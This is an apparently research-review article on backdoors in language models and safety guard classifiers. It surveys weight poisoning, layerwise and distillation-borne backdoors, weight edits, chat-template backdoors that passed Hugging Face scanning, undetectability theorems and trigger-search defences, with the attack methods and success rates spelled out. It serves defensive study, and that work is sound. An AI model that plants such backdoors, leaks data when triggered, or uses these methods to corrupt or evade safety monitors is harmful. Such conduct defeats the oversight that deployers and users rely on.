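In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig tampered with the weights of BERT, a Google language model that developers at the time commonly fine-tuned into text classifiers. A simulated victim, whose training settings the attacker did not know, then fine-tuned the tampered weights on clean data to judge film reviews, detect spam or detect toxic posts. The attacker wanted the toxicity detector, which is similar to an AI safety classifier, to label toxic posts non-toxic whenever they contained certain rare words.

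Fine-tuning can undo such a backdoor. Let θ stand for the model's weights. The attacker's loss, L_P, is low when toxic text with the trigger gets the label "non-toxic", and L_FT is the victim's loss on clean data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. A fine-tuning step with step size η changes the weights by −η∇L_FT(θ), which changes the attacker's loss by about

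change in L_P ≈ −η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

If the dot product is positive, the step helps both the victim and the attacker. If it is negative, the step improves the victim's classifier but raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor.

The linear guard described earlier shows how the two can conflict. Clean examples don't contain the mark, so fine-tuning leaves the mark's weight at −7. But fine-tuning may raise the weight for harmful content, which also counts in marked harmful text. If that weight rises from +6 to +11, marked harmful text scores +1 instead of −4, and the guard flags it again, with a probability of 73%.

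To reduce the conflict, Kurita and colleagues trained the tampered weights to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero while the gradients agree and grows as they conflict, so this training favours weights from which the victim's next step will not undo the backdoor. It offers no guarantee about the thousands of steps after that. An attacker without the victim's data can estimate L_FT from a similar public dataset. The strongest version of the attack also changed how the model represented the trigger words before this training began.

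The table gives the share of toxic posts containing the trigger that the classifier labelled non-toxic after the victim fine-tuned it. An untampered model mislabelled 7.3% of them.

| Attacker's method | Attacker has the victim's data | Attacker uses the Jigsaw dataset | Attacker uses a Twitter dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on poisoned data | 99.2% | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| With the penalty | 100% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
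| With the penalty and altered trigger words | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

The victim would have had little reason to suspect tampering. The tampered models had F1 scores, which account for both missed toxic posts and false alarms, between 77.3 and 81.2, compared with 80.2 for the clean model.

The penalty contributed less than its prominence in the paper suggests. Ordinary poisoned training alone produced a backdoor that worked at least 74% of the time. When the attacker had to use other data, the penalty added 6 to 8 percentage points, and altering the trigger words added another 13 to 16.

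Kurita and colleagues also had the victim fine-tune more aggressively, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size. Ordinary poisoning then worked 50% to 57% of the time, but the strongest version still worked 82% to 100% of the time.

Spam was harder to attack. Even with the victim's data, the strongest version of the attack got only 58% of spam through. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signals of spam in their dataset were too obvious for the trigger to outweigh. Blatantly harmful text might also be harder to get past a guard, though this pattern may not hold for newer models, because the poisoned guards of Huang and colleagues missed plainly worded requests more often than they missed most jailbreaks.

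### Larger steps and deeper backdoors

Aggressive fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, so Kurita and colleagues suggested that victims could defend themselves by fine-tuning with steps almost large enough to make training fail. The next year, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) showed how an attacker could prepare for this defense.

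BERT processes text through a stack of layers. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers much more than the lower ones. Backdoors from earlier attacks were mostly in the upper layers. Li and colleagues planted theirs throughout the stack, so that the lower layers also responded to the trigger.

They then fine-tuned with steps five times as large as those used for the poisoning. On short film reviews, the attack with Kurita's penalty but without the altered trigger words worked only 18% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a clean model. The layerwise attack worked 56.5% of the time, but it lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5%, a loss that a careful victim might notice. Even larger steps stopped the model from learning the task properly, so a victim cannot keep increasing them until the backdoor disappears.

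The trigger worked less often in long texts. Li and colleagues planted a layerwise backdoor using the short reviews, then tested it on reviews averaging 230 words, where it worked 15% of the time with one copy of the trigger and 56% with ten. This would not hinder an attacker much, because he writes the prompt and can repeat the trigger. Li and colleagues tested sentiment and spam classifiers, so the toxicity results of Kurita and colleagues are still the closest of these experiments to a test on a guard model.

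### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on larger models

BERT is small by current standards, and a newer base model might lose a backdoor either more easily or less easily. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents built on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made an agent send private information to an outside server.

Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on heavily poisoned data, with a poisoning rate of 50% for agents that call software tools and 25% for agents that browse the web. They used no special technique to help the backdoor survive. They then fine-tuned the tool-using agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, and the web agents on a clean version of the poisoned data. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on the tool-using agents and every time on the web agents.

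Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded an agent with a 5% poisoning rate for completing clean tasks. After three passes through the training tasks, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, so the backdoor never affected the reward.

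These figures may overstate how well a backdoor would survive in a guard. An agent's clean training data contains little that opposes the planted behaviour, but a guard's contains thousands of harmful texts labelled unsafe, and the attacker wants similar texts labelled safe. However, the backdoor in Kurita's toxicity classifier survived the same kind of training. Guard developers therefore cannot count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model, though methods designed for that purpose may do better.

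### Backdoors that pass from a teacher to a student

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a chat model with a backdoor would pass it on to its students even when the training prompts were clean. The students learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the teacher's written answer.

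Six earlier backdoors mostly failed to transfer from teacher models to their students. When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but the students complied with less than 6%. The trigger words were so rare in the training prompts that the students were trained on almost no examples of how the teachers responded to them.

De Muri and colleagues then tried a trigger made of several common words that seldom occur together. Each word shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and the student learns these shifts from ordinary text. When the attacker had correctly guessed which dataset the developer would use, a 3-billion-parameter student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.9% of those without it. The best result, 59.9% with the trigger and 6.4% without it, came when the attacker had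 prepared for three datasets, including the one the developer used.

Other results are weaker than they first appear. In two of the tests where the attacker prepared for only one dataset and the developer used another, the students complied with 7.8% and 8.9% of triggered requests, but students of a clean teacher complied with about 9% of harmful requests on the same datasets without any trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, and its developer would surely notice the second figure. When a Llama teacher trained a Mistral student, the trigger made no difference.

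Many guards, including the one by Choi and colleagues, learn from other models, but usually only from their labels. A "safe" or "unsafe" label carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, so a backdoor seems unlikely to spread to a guard through labels on clean text.

The risk is greater if some of the text contains the trigger, because a corrupted labelling model would then mark harmful examples as safe and the guard's developer would unknowingly train on them. About 25 such examples were enough to plant a backdoor in Lelle's guard. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an agent can learn a planted behaviour from a teacher's outputs alone. Their teacher had no backdoor, but instructions hidden in a tool's output misled it in 200 of 4,000 training examples. After training, the student leaked data in every test where the same text appeared, up from 17% beforehand.

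To corrupt a guard this way, an attacker would have to tamper with the labelling model and get marked text into the pool it labels. Taking labels from several unrelated models, as Choi and colleagues did, makes this harder because the other models can outvote the corrupted one.

Larger training steps, which weakened Kurita's backdoor, made this one stronger. When De Muri and colleagues raised the student's step size by a factor of 2.5, attack success rose from 23.9% to 59.6%, because the training itself carried the backdoor to the student. The students had no further training after distillation, so the results do not show how long an inherited backdoor would last.

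### Edits made directly to the weights

An attacker may be able to backdoor a finished checkpoint without further training. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), Yin, Han and colleagues calculated a change to the weights of three chat models and applied it directly. They needed only a small set of sample prompts, and as few as 16 harmful ones gave stable results.

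Earlier edits of this kind tied the trigger to an opening word of agreement, such as "Sure". The model often agreed and then refused. With one of these methods, Llama 2 began about 81% of its answers to harmful requests by agreeing, but only 38.5% of the answers were harmful. Yin and colleagues instead targeted an internal pattern of activity that separates compliance from refusal. They also restricted the edit so that it barely affected text without the trigger.

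The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered before and after the edit. The last column gives the edited model's average score on three tests of general ability, as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0% → 60.0% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.0% → 53.5% | 1.4% → 2.3% | 98.6% |
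| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% → 45.7% | 4.9% → 6.3% | 97.2% |

Without the restriction, Llama 3 answered 63.7% of harmful requests even when the trigger was absent, and it kept only 61% of its general ability. When the trigger was a common English word, the edited model answered 61.3% of harmful requests that did not contain it. This type of edit therefore seems to work better with rare strings as triggers than with the everyday topics that Huang and colleagues used.

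Yin and colleagues did not test a guard, but a guard might be easier to edit than a chat model. An edit to a chat model has to keep it complying for a whole answer, whereas many guards give their verdict in a word or two, which leaves no room to reverse it. The older edits, which control only the start of an answer, might therefore be enough to flip a guard's label.

Yin and colleagues also did not measure how fine-tuning affects the edit. They changed the early and middle layers, and Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT leaves those layers mostly unchanged. If the same is true here, the edit could well survive, but this is a guess based on a much smaller model.

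### Compressed copies that behave differently from the original

Deployers often compress models to save memory, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Rounding is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so it would probably preserve a backdoor too. Because many different sets of weights round to the same compressed model, an attacker could also look for a set that behaves normally at full precision and shows the backdoor only after rounding.

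For example, suppose the linear guard's trigger consists of four rare words, each with a weight of −0.6. A harmful text that contains all four scores −3 + 6 − 2.4 = +0.6, so the guard gives it a 65% probability of being unsafe and flags it. If the deployer rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, each of the four becomes −1. The score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, so the guard passes the text. Someone who tested only the original guard would see it catch the attack.

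A real guard has millions or billions of weights, and compression usually rounds them much more finely, but small changes to many weights can add up in the same way. Fine-tuning before compression could remove the backdoor. If it moved each of the four weights from −0.6 to −0.4, they would all round to zero. But clean examples don't change the weights of words they don't contain, so fine-tuning on them might leave the backdoor intact. The example shows that the two files can give different labels, but not how easily an attacker could achieve this with a real guard.

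Deployers also often get compressed model files from strangers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the compressed files that most people run. About 90% of the compressed models on Hugging Face use the GGUF format, which packs the weights and several other components into one file.

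### Instructions hidden in a chat template

One of those components is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It adds markers that show who is speaking, along with any standing instructions, and it runs every time someone uses the model. An attacker can rewrite the template without changing the weights.

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 chat models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template silently added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The trigger was an ordinary polite request that a user might well make by chance.

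Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and fell to 14.8% with both the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone made very little difference. The results held in four programs for running models.

Models varied in how closely they followed the hidden instruction. The largest Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while one small Qwen model still answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more closely tend to be more vulnerable, though they do not claim to have shown causation.

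None of the 18 models was a guard, but the finding matters for guards too. Guards built from chat models need an instruction that defines what counts as unsafe, and developers often keep this policy in the template. An altered template could add an exception to the policy whenever the trigger appears. This might work on a guard trained to apply whatever policy it is given but fail on one trained on a single fixed policy.

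Fogel and colleagues also tested templates that contain safety instructions. Combined with a safety-minded system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), these templates raised chat models' refusal rate on jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%.

A template can also affect a guard that ignores added instructions. The template determines which parts of a conversation reach the model, so an altered template could leave out the harmful part. The guard would then correctly label the remaining text as harmless, but that label would be wrong for the full conversation. Fogel and colleagues did not test this variation.

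Fine-tuning a guard does not remove a template backdoor, because training changes the weights and not the template, which is separate text. The deployer can remove the backdoor by replacing the altered template with the developer's original.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the code that defines how a model's layers fit together. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this with models that process both images and text. Their code checks the input for a trigger and changes the output of one layer only if it finds one:

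altered layer output = normal layer output + s × T

Here T is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed shift towards the behaviour the attacker wants. T is always 0 on clean examples, so fine-tuning on clean data gives no signal to change s. Training could still change the later layers enough to weaken the effect. The formula does not depend on images, and a deployer who runs a text guard with code from its publisher would face the same risk, though Briglia and colleagues did not attack a text guard.

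### Uploading altered templates to Hugging Face

Fogel and colleagues also tested whether Hugging Face, which scans every upload, would detect backdoored templates. They uploaded several GGUF files containing such templates. The scanners look for known malware, data that can run unwanted code when a program loads it, and other known weaknesses in model files. The scanners raised no warning about the templates, and the researchers then removed the files.

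The scanners worked as designed. They look for ordinary malware, which people have hidden in model files on the hub. A backdoored template contains no malware and uses the same commands as a normal template. The harm comes from the instructions it gives the model.

The test was small, and the paper shows a completed scan for only one of the files, but it is direct evidence that an altered template could pass the hub's checks at the time. It does not show that anyone would have downloaded the files. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates, so the potential reach is large.

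Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers. Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

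## Proofs about whether a planted backdoor can be found

LM Studio advises users to review the models they download, but this helps only if a review can find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no feasible review can find the backdoor in some models. They imagined a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it flip the label of any input by altering the input slightly.

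Their definition of "undetectable" is a guessing game. An examiner receives a classifier that came either from honest training or from the dishonest procedure, and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every examiner with feasible computing time,

| P(answers "backdoored" when it is) − P(answers "backdoored" when it is not) |

is negligible. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows.

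Whether a planted backdoor can be found depends on what the examiner can see. A query-only examiner chooses inputs and sees the outputs. An examiner with full access also sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, the training data.

### An examiner who can only send queries

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues start with a simple backdoor triggered by a secret n-bit code. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that splits the input's bits into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of ones. If the n results match the code, the component overrides the label. Each input matches exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible codes, so an examiner who sends q queries has a probability of at most q/2ⁿ of triggering the override. With a 128-bit code, a billion queries a second for a hundred years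 would give a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰.

Anyone who reads the weights can find this code and use it, so the full construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which checks the signature but does not help anyone produce a new one.

Applied to a guard, let G be the honest version and G* the backdoored one. Each input consists of a request m and some attached characters σ:

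G*(m, σ) = "safe" if σ is a valid signature of m

G*(m, σ) = G(m, σ) otherwise

Ordinary prompts contain no valid signature, so the two guards label them identically. The attacker gets a harmful request through by signing it with the private key and attaching the signature. An examiner who found an input that the guards label differently would have produced a valid signature without the private key. If forging signatures is infeasible, the examiner cannot feasibly tell the guards apart by querying them, whichever queries they choose.

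The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Any one-way function can be used to build a secure signature scheme.

Each request needs its own signature, so a deployer who finds one triggered prompt in the logs cannot work out how to trigger the guard on another, and blocking that signature stops only that request. Fine-tuning on clean examples may also fail to remove the backdoor, because they never set off the signature check and so may give its weights no gradient.

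But the theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights. That person might see that the guard has a backdoor and still be unable to find an input that triggers it. Detecting the backdoor is enough for a deployer, since the sensible response is to discard the guard. The theorem also applies only to examiners who have no inputs that trigger the backdoor. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the prompt contains a signature, which could look like a long random string.

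### An examiner who can read the weights

The second theorem allows full access but covers only a narrow class of models. In the main version, the classifier has one hidden layer of random weights that nobody trains. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The label is the sign of the score. An honest company draws the numbers in each gᵢ independently from a normal distribution. The dishonest company chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which flips the label.

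The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an examiner would have to notice that the vectors gᵢ cluster in thin layers perpendicular to k. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that detecting these layers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that at least one of two problems about finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. Unlike a signature, the key is easy to steal once used, because subtracting the original input from the altered one gives k.

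In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the planted one. The backdoor is therefore hidden but gives its owner no special power.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and examiners with unlimited computing time. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. An examiner's advantage is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 10%, so the guarantee is strong only under heavy compression.

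Unlike the others, this backdoor leaves the output almost unchanged when the secret vector is added, even though the input changes a lot. To exploit this in a guard, an attacker would need a harmful text that equals a harmless one plus the secret vector, but adding a fixed vector to a text would almost always produce nonsense.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the method as far from practical, as does *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). The theorem also compares the backdoored model with an "honest" model that itself contains scrambled circuits. Ordinary language models contain no such circuits, so the theorem does not show that the backdoor could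 go unnoticed in an ordinary model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the results. With three calls, the chance of an error is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

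Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the correct output for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two outputs. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, and an attacker who wants the model to pass accuracy tests cannot corrupt its outputs on many such inputs. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input dimensions, but in the basic version, small errors in the model's outputs grow with the number of dimensions.

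The paper also proves versions for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. The defender needs to know nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, which is easy to measure. However, the correct labels must have a known mathematical structure, and the paper shows that no removal method can be secure for every kind of data.

No one has shown that guards meet this condition. No known rule gives the correct label for one prompt from the labels of two random others. A simpler method averages the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input, which does not require such a rule. But an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the labels of all the nearby inputs too.

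### Recognising a triggered input

A deployer could also leave the backdoor in place and try to catch each triggered prompt as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible for a defender who can read the weights. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier f from a known class.
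2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution. Here the trigger is a whole input.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must label x* differently from f but disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger in step 2 must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored classifiers could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which label was the original.

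With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. To win, the defender trains new classifiers on small random samples labelled by the suspect classifier. If ε is one in a million, each sample holds about 200,000 inputs and has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an altered label. The new classifiers then vote on the suspicious input, and the defender rejects the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect classifier.

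This gives little assurance for guards. Large neural networks generally have a very high VC dimension, so triggered inputs would have to be extremely rare for the guarantee to hold, but the themes that Huang and colleagues used as triggers occur in ordinary conversation. The exact procedure also takes exponential time.

Faster defences exist for some classes of model. In a decision tree, each yes-or-no question halves the share of random inputs that remain, so a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input ends up that deep at most about once in a million. A backdoor that changes very few labels has to put its trigger on a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. This proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of text.

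Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of feasible size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker scrambles the classifier so that even someone with both the weights and the trigger cannot tell that anything is wrong. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient detector can work on every network. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, and a detector could still work well on the guards that developers train in practice.

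### Do the theorems cover real guards?

| Result | Backdoor from poisoned data | Ordinary fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, query-only examiner | No, the attacker must build in a signature check | Yes, if the attacker can add that component |
| Random features, full access | No, the attacker must choose the random weights | No, the hidden layer must be random and untrained |
| Removal without detection | Yes | No, unless the correct labels have a suitable structure |
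| Recognising triggers, unlimited computing | Yes, if the trigger is random and rare enough | In principle, but with a very weak guarantee |

The two defensive results cover poisoned data because they allow the attacker to change the model in any way. The undetectability theorems require an attacker who designs the backdoor's mechanism, which someone who only poisons data cannot do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning would not meet their definition, because existing statistical tests can detect its traces. They base this on earlier work, and nobody has proved that every poisoned model is detectable.

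Trained backdoors also tend to be less exact than signature-based ones. A signature with one wrong character doesn't activate the backdoor, so near misses don't help a searcher. The guard that Huang and colleagues poisoned responded even to reworded triggers, so someone searching for its trigger would only need to find something close to it.

The full-access theorem does not extend to a fine-tuned transformer because the theorem's proof needs a known distribution of honestly trained weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that pretrained models have no such known distribution, and that a planted signal would also have to persist through many layers.

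The signature theorem applies most directly to a guard that a company hosts on its own servers, since customers can only send queries. A deployer who downloads a checkpoint can inspect it, and an added signature check would stand out in a standard architecture. The attacker could try to hide the check inside the existing layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network, but they do not prove that such a network would look like a naturally trained one.

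### The cryptographic assumptions after 2026

Several results in 2026 weakened beliefs about which problems are hard, but none of the published ones refutes the assumptions behind these theorems. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would rule out one-way functions, but the new algorithm is slower than that. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to work out what the result might mean for a family of lattice problems. The resulting attack takes slightly less than exponential time in some cases and is not practical.

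In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The random-features theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them, according to a group of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that even for structured lattices, the speed-up appears only at sizes far larger than those in use.

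The signature theorem is even more robust because an attacker can use any secure signature scheme. In August, Universiteit Leiden (2026) reported that the designers of one lattice-based scheme, HAWK, had withdrawn it from standardisation after an AI-assisted attack. The attack exploited HAWK's particular design, and some other schemes do not use lattices.

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether separate weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI affect the assumptions behind these proofs. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that this advice concerned those weaknesses. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

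## Experiments on finding and removing a backdoor

The undetectability theorems do not cover backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, so only experiments can show whether defenders can find them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models and tried several ways of recovering the triggers. Some of these models classify prompts as safe or harmful, as a guard model does, and their backdoor makes them label harmful prompts safe.

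### The ToxScreen models

Hughes and colleagues started from six open chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, write in a gloomy tone, criticise one famous person, or label harmful prompts as safe. Most triggers were a single common token, a phrase, a group of names for one politician, or a slang style. Any mention of the famous person triggered the criticism. The poisoning rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every set-up, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

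The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but does not know whether the model is poisoned. The defender also has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no information about the trigger. A deployer who downloads a guard model from a model hub is in much the same position.

For the labelling task, a standing instruction told the chat model to classify each message with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers fine-tuned it on harmful prompts labelled "unsafe", harmless prompts labelled "safe", and poisoned examples, which were harmful prompts that contained the trigger and were labelled "safe". The dataset sizes they give imply roughly 70 to 110 poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each backdoored model labelled "safe".

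| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 100% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 70% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 96% | 8% |

These figures are for the strongest backdoor on each model, so the other backdoors did no better and often did worse. Model size does not explain the differences. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly learned this backdoor, yet it was the easiest to train to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The untriggered miss rates of 13% and 14% would not alarm many deployers, since released guard models miss as much on some benchmarks.

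All six are chat models that the researchers prompted to classify and then fine-tuned on a small dataset. None is a released guard, which is often trained on far more examples. The results are still the closest available to a test of trigger recovery on guards. In an earlier post about the project, Hughes and colleagues reported that a trigger planted with examples of code also made a model label other kinds of text as safe. An attacker may therefore not need to poison examples of every kind of harm.

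### Trying candidate tokens one at a time

The simplest search adds a candidate token to harmful prompts and counts how many the model then labels safe. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They tried every candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, aim and trigger, and in the top three in 17. It flipped between 83% and 100% of the labels on the classifiers built from Gemma and the smallest and largest Llama models. No token had a comparable effect on the clean versions.

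The search worked less well on two other classifiers. The planted trigger ranked first on the Qwen classifier, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so its rank was uninformative. On the OLMo classifier, the planted trigger ranked only 23rd because other tokens worked better. The abstract's claim that this search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong, since a trigger's rank depends on both its own strength and how many other tokens flip the label.

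The training data may explain the Qwen result. Harmful prompts were labelled unsafe when nothing was added and safe when the trigger was added, so the presence of any added text predicts the labels as well as the trigger itself does. A guard trained on many messy real prompts would probably be less likely to mistake other added text for the trigger.

A deployer does not need to identify the trigger to decide whether to use a guard. If random tokens change the guard's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", it is unfit for use whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that a chat model is itself anomalous if many strings can jailbreak it.

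Two features of the test made the search easier than it would be in practice. The planted trigger was always among the candidates, whereas a real defender would have to include it by luck or test the whole vocabulary. Qwen 2.5, for example, has about 152,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain a given token only 16% of the time. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. This advantage may be small, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly affects whether it works.

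### What the search costs

Trying single tokens takes

24,000 candidates × 150 prompts = 3.6 million queries

If the trigger consists of two tokens in a fixed order, the defender has to try every ordered pair:

24,000² pairs × 150 prompts = 86.4 billion queries

If the deployer's hardware could classify, for example, 1,000 short prompts a second, the single-token search would take an hour and the two-token search would take 1,000 days. A third token would multiply the time by another 24,000. Using the full Qwen vocabulary instead of 24,000 tokens would make the single-token search about six times as long and the two-token search about 40 times as long.

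The deployer can cut these figures by first testing each pair on three prompts and dropping it unless all three labels flip. This first stage takes 1.7 billion queries, or 20 days. If an ordinary pair flips a label 5% of the time, and the flips are independent, about one pair in 8,000 passes by chance, or 72,000 in total. Testing those pairs on all 150 prompts takes another three hours. A trigger that works 96% of the time has an 88% chance of passing the first stage.

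Searching for parts of a trigger could take even less computation. Suppose each word of a two-word trigger has a weight of −2.5 in the linear guard described earlier. A harmful text scores +3 on its own, +0.5 with one trigger word and −2 with both, so its probability of being unsafe falls from 95% to 62% and then to 12%. One word does not change the label, but a deployer who records probabilities would notice the drop and find both words with a single-token search. This fails if the guard responds only when both words are present, which a neural network can learn to do.

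None of these searches suits a trigger that is a style or a broad topic, though they may still find part of it. When Hughes and colleagues used several names for one politician as the trigger, the names of two other politicians, absent from the training data, also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A search that includes one well-chosen example of each common topic might therefore find the kind of backdoor that Huang and colleagues planted, with much less computation than a search through all pairs of tokens.

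### Why gradient search found other strings

A search guided by gradients does not have to try every string. Hughes and colleagues tested one such method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, tests the most promising ones, and repeats this for up to 300 rounds. It never found a planted trigger, only ordinary jailbreaks.

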